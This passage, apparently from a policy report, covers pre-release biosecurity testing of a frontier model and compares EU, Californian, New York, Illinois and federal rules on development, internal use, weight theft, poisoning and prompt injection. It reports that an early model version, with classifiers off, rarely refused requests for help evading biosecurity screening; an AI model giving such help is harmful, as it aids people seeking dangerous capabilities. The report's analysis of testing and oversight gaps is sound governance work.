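SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, found another weakness in testing. It received access on October 26, sent early findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the external classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test. Every version with the full public safeguards had refused them from the start.

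Customers would therefore have been protected on this test even without the repair, but only by the classifiers. The repair is good evidence that testing before release can improve a model. However, SecureBio had less than three weeks for the work, and the release came four days after its final report.

OpenAI published the card on the day of release, after its staff had been using the models. The card described that internal use, but too late for the public to object to it, so METR's argument for earlier disclosure still applies.

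### What the laws cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers more of a model's life than the American laws. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who follow it assess risks during development and after release, and protect unreleased weights from at least insiders and non-state attackers.

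In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets the code and California's law. It sets risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that developers must assess under the code. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework a year earlier, saying that it would rely on terms of use and monitoring instead. Regulation seems to have widened what OpenAI formally assesses.

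The main gap in the EU's rules is models that a developer never puts on the market. The AI Act's duties mostly depend on market release, and Constantin points out that its reporting rules may not cover the internal model responsible for most of the July attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The same developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

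SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own rules and follow them, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. The developer can change its rules if it publishes its reasons. GovAI notes that company frameworks were also a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a company's weak commitment can become a weak legal duty.

California and the EU also treat theft differently. Under the EU code, a developer should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. California requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a thief who copied a model and used it quietly.

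New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

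Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors could check protections that outsiders can't see, such as limits on who can access the weights, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

The White House memorandum of April 2026 addresses foreign companies' distillation of deployed American models. In it, Michael Kratsios promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The memorandum places no new duties on developers, and the joint advisory of September added non-binding recommendations.

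Federal officials have also influenced releases without a new law. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. Three proposals before Congress would give the government formal powers over releases, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

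| Measure | Where it mainly acts | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Development, release and use | Models used only inside a company, at least in part |
| California SB 53 | Development and release, with incident reports during use | Any minimum level of security; reports of thefts that injure nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Development and release, with incident reports during use | Smaller developers; independent audits |
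| Illinois SB 315 | Development and release, with audits from 2028 | Independent checks before 2028 |
| White House memorandum | Use, specifically distillation by foreign companies | Poisoning, theft of weights and other misuse |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Mainly release, through evaluations and the power to block models | Binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release, through prior approval | Internal use, if approval is needed only for release |
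| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Development, through government evaluators inside companies; use, through liability | The first 18 months, for most of its measures |

The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in development. It would place evaluators inside companies, let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under the Act, a company injured in an incident like the one in July could seek compensation. The proposal has one Republican backer and is still a discussion draft.

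Both the frameworks and the laws address poisoning less explicitly than theft or misuse. Google lists checking training data for tampering among its possible security measures, and Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for suspicious data and behaviour by insiders. A developer could include similar checks in the framework it publishes under state law, but California's law doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

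Rules about catastrophes also cover prompt injection poorly. An agent that leaks one company's files may seriously harm that company, but the harm may be far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Privacy law, contracts and general security rules may still apply, and they often place duties on the business that runs the agent as well as on the model's developer.
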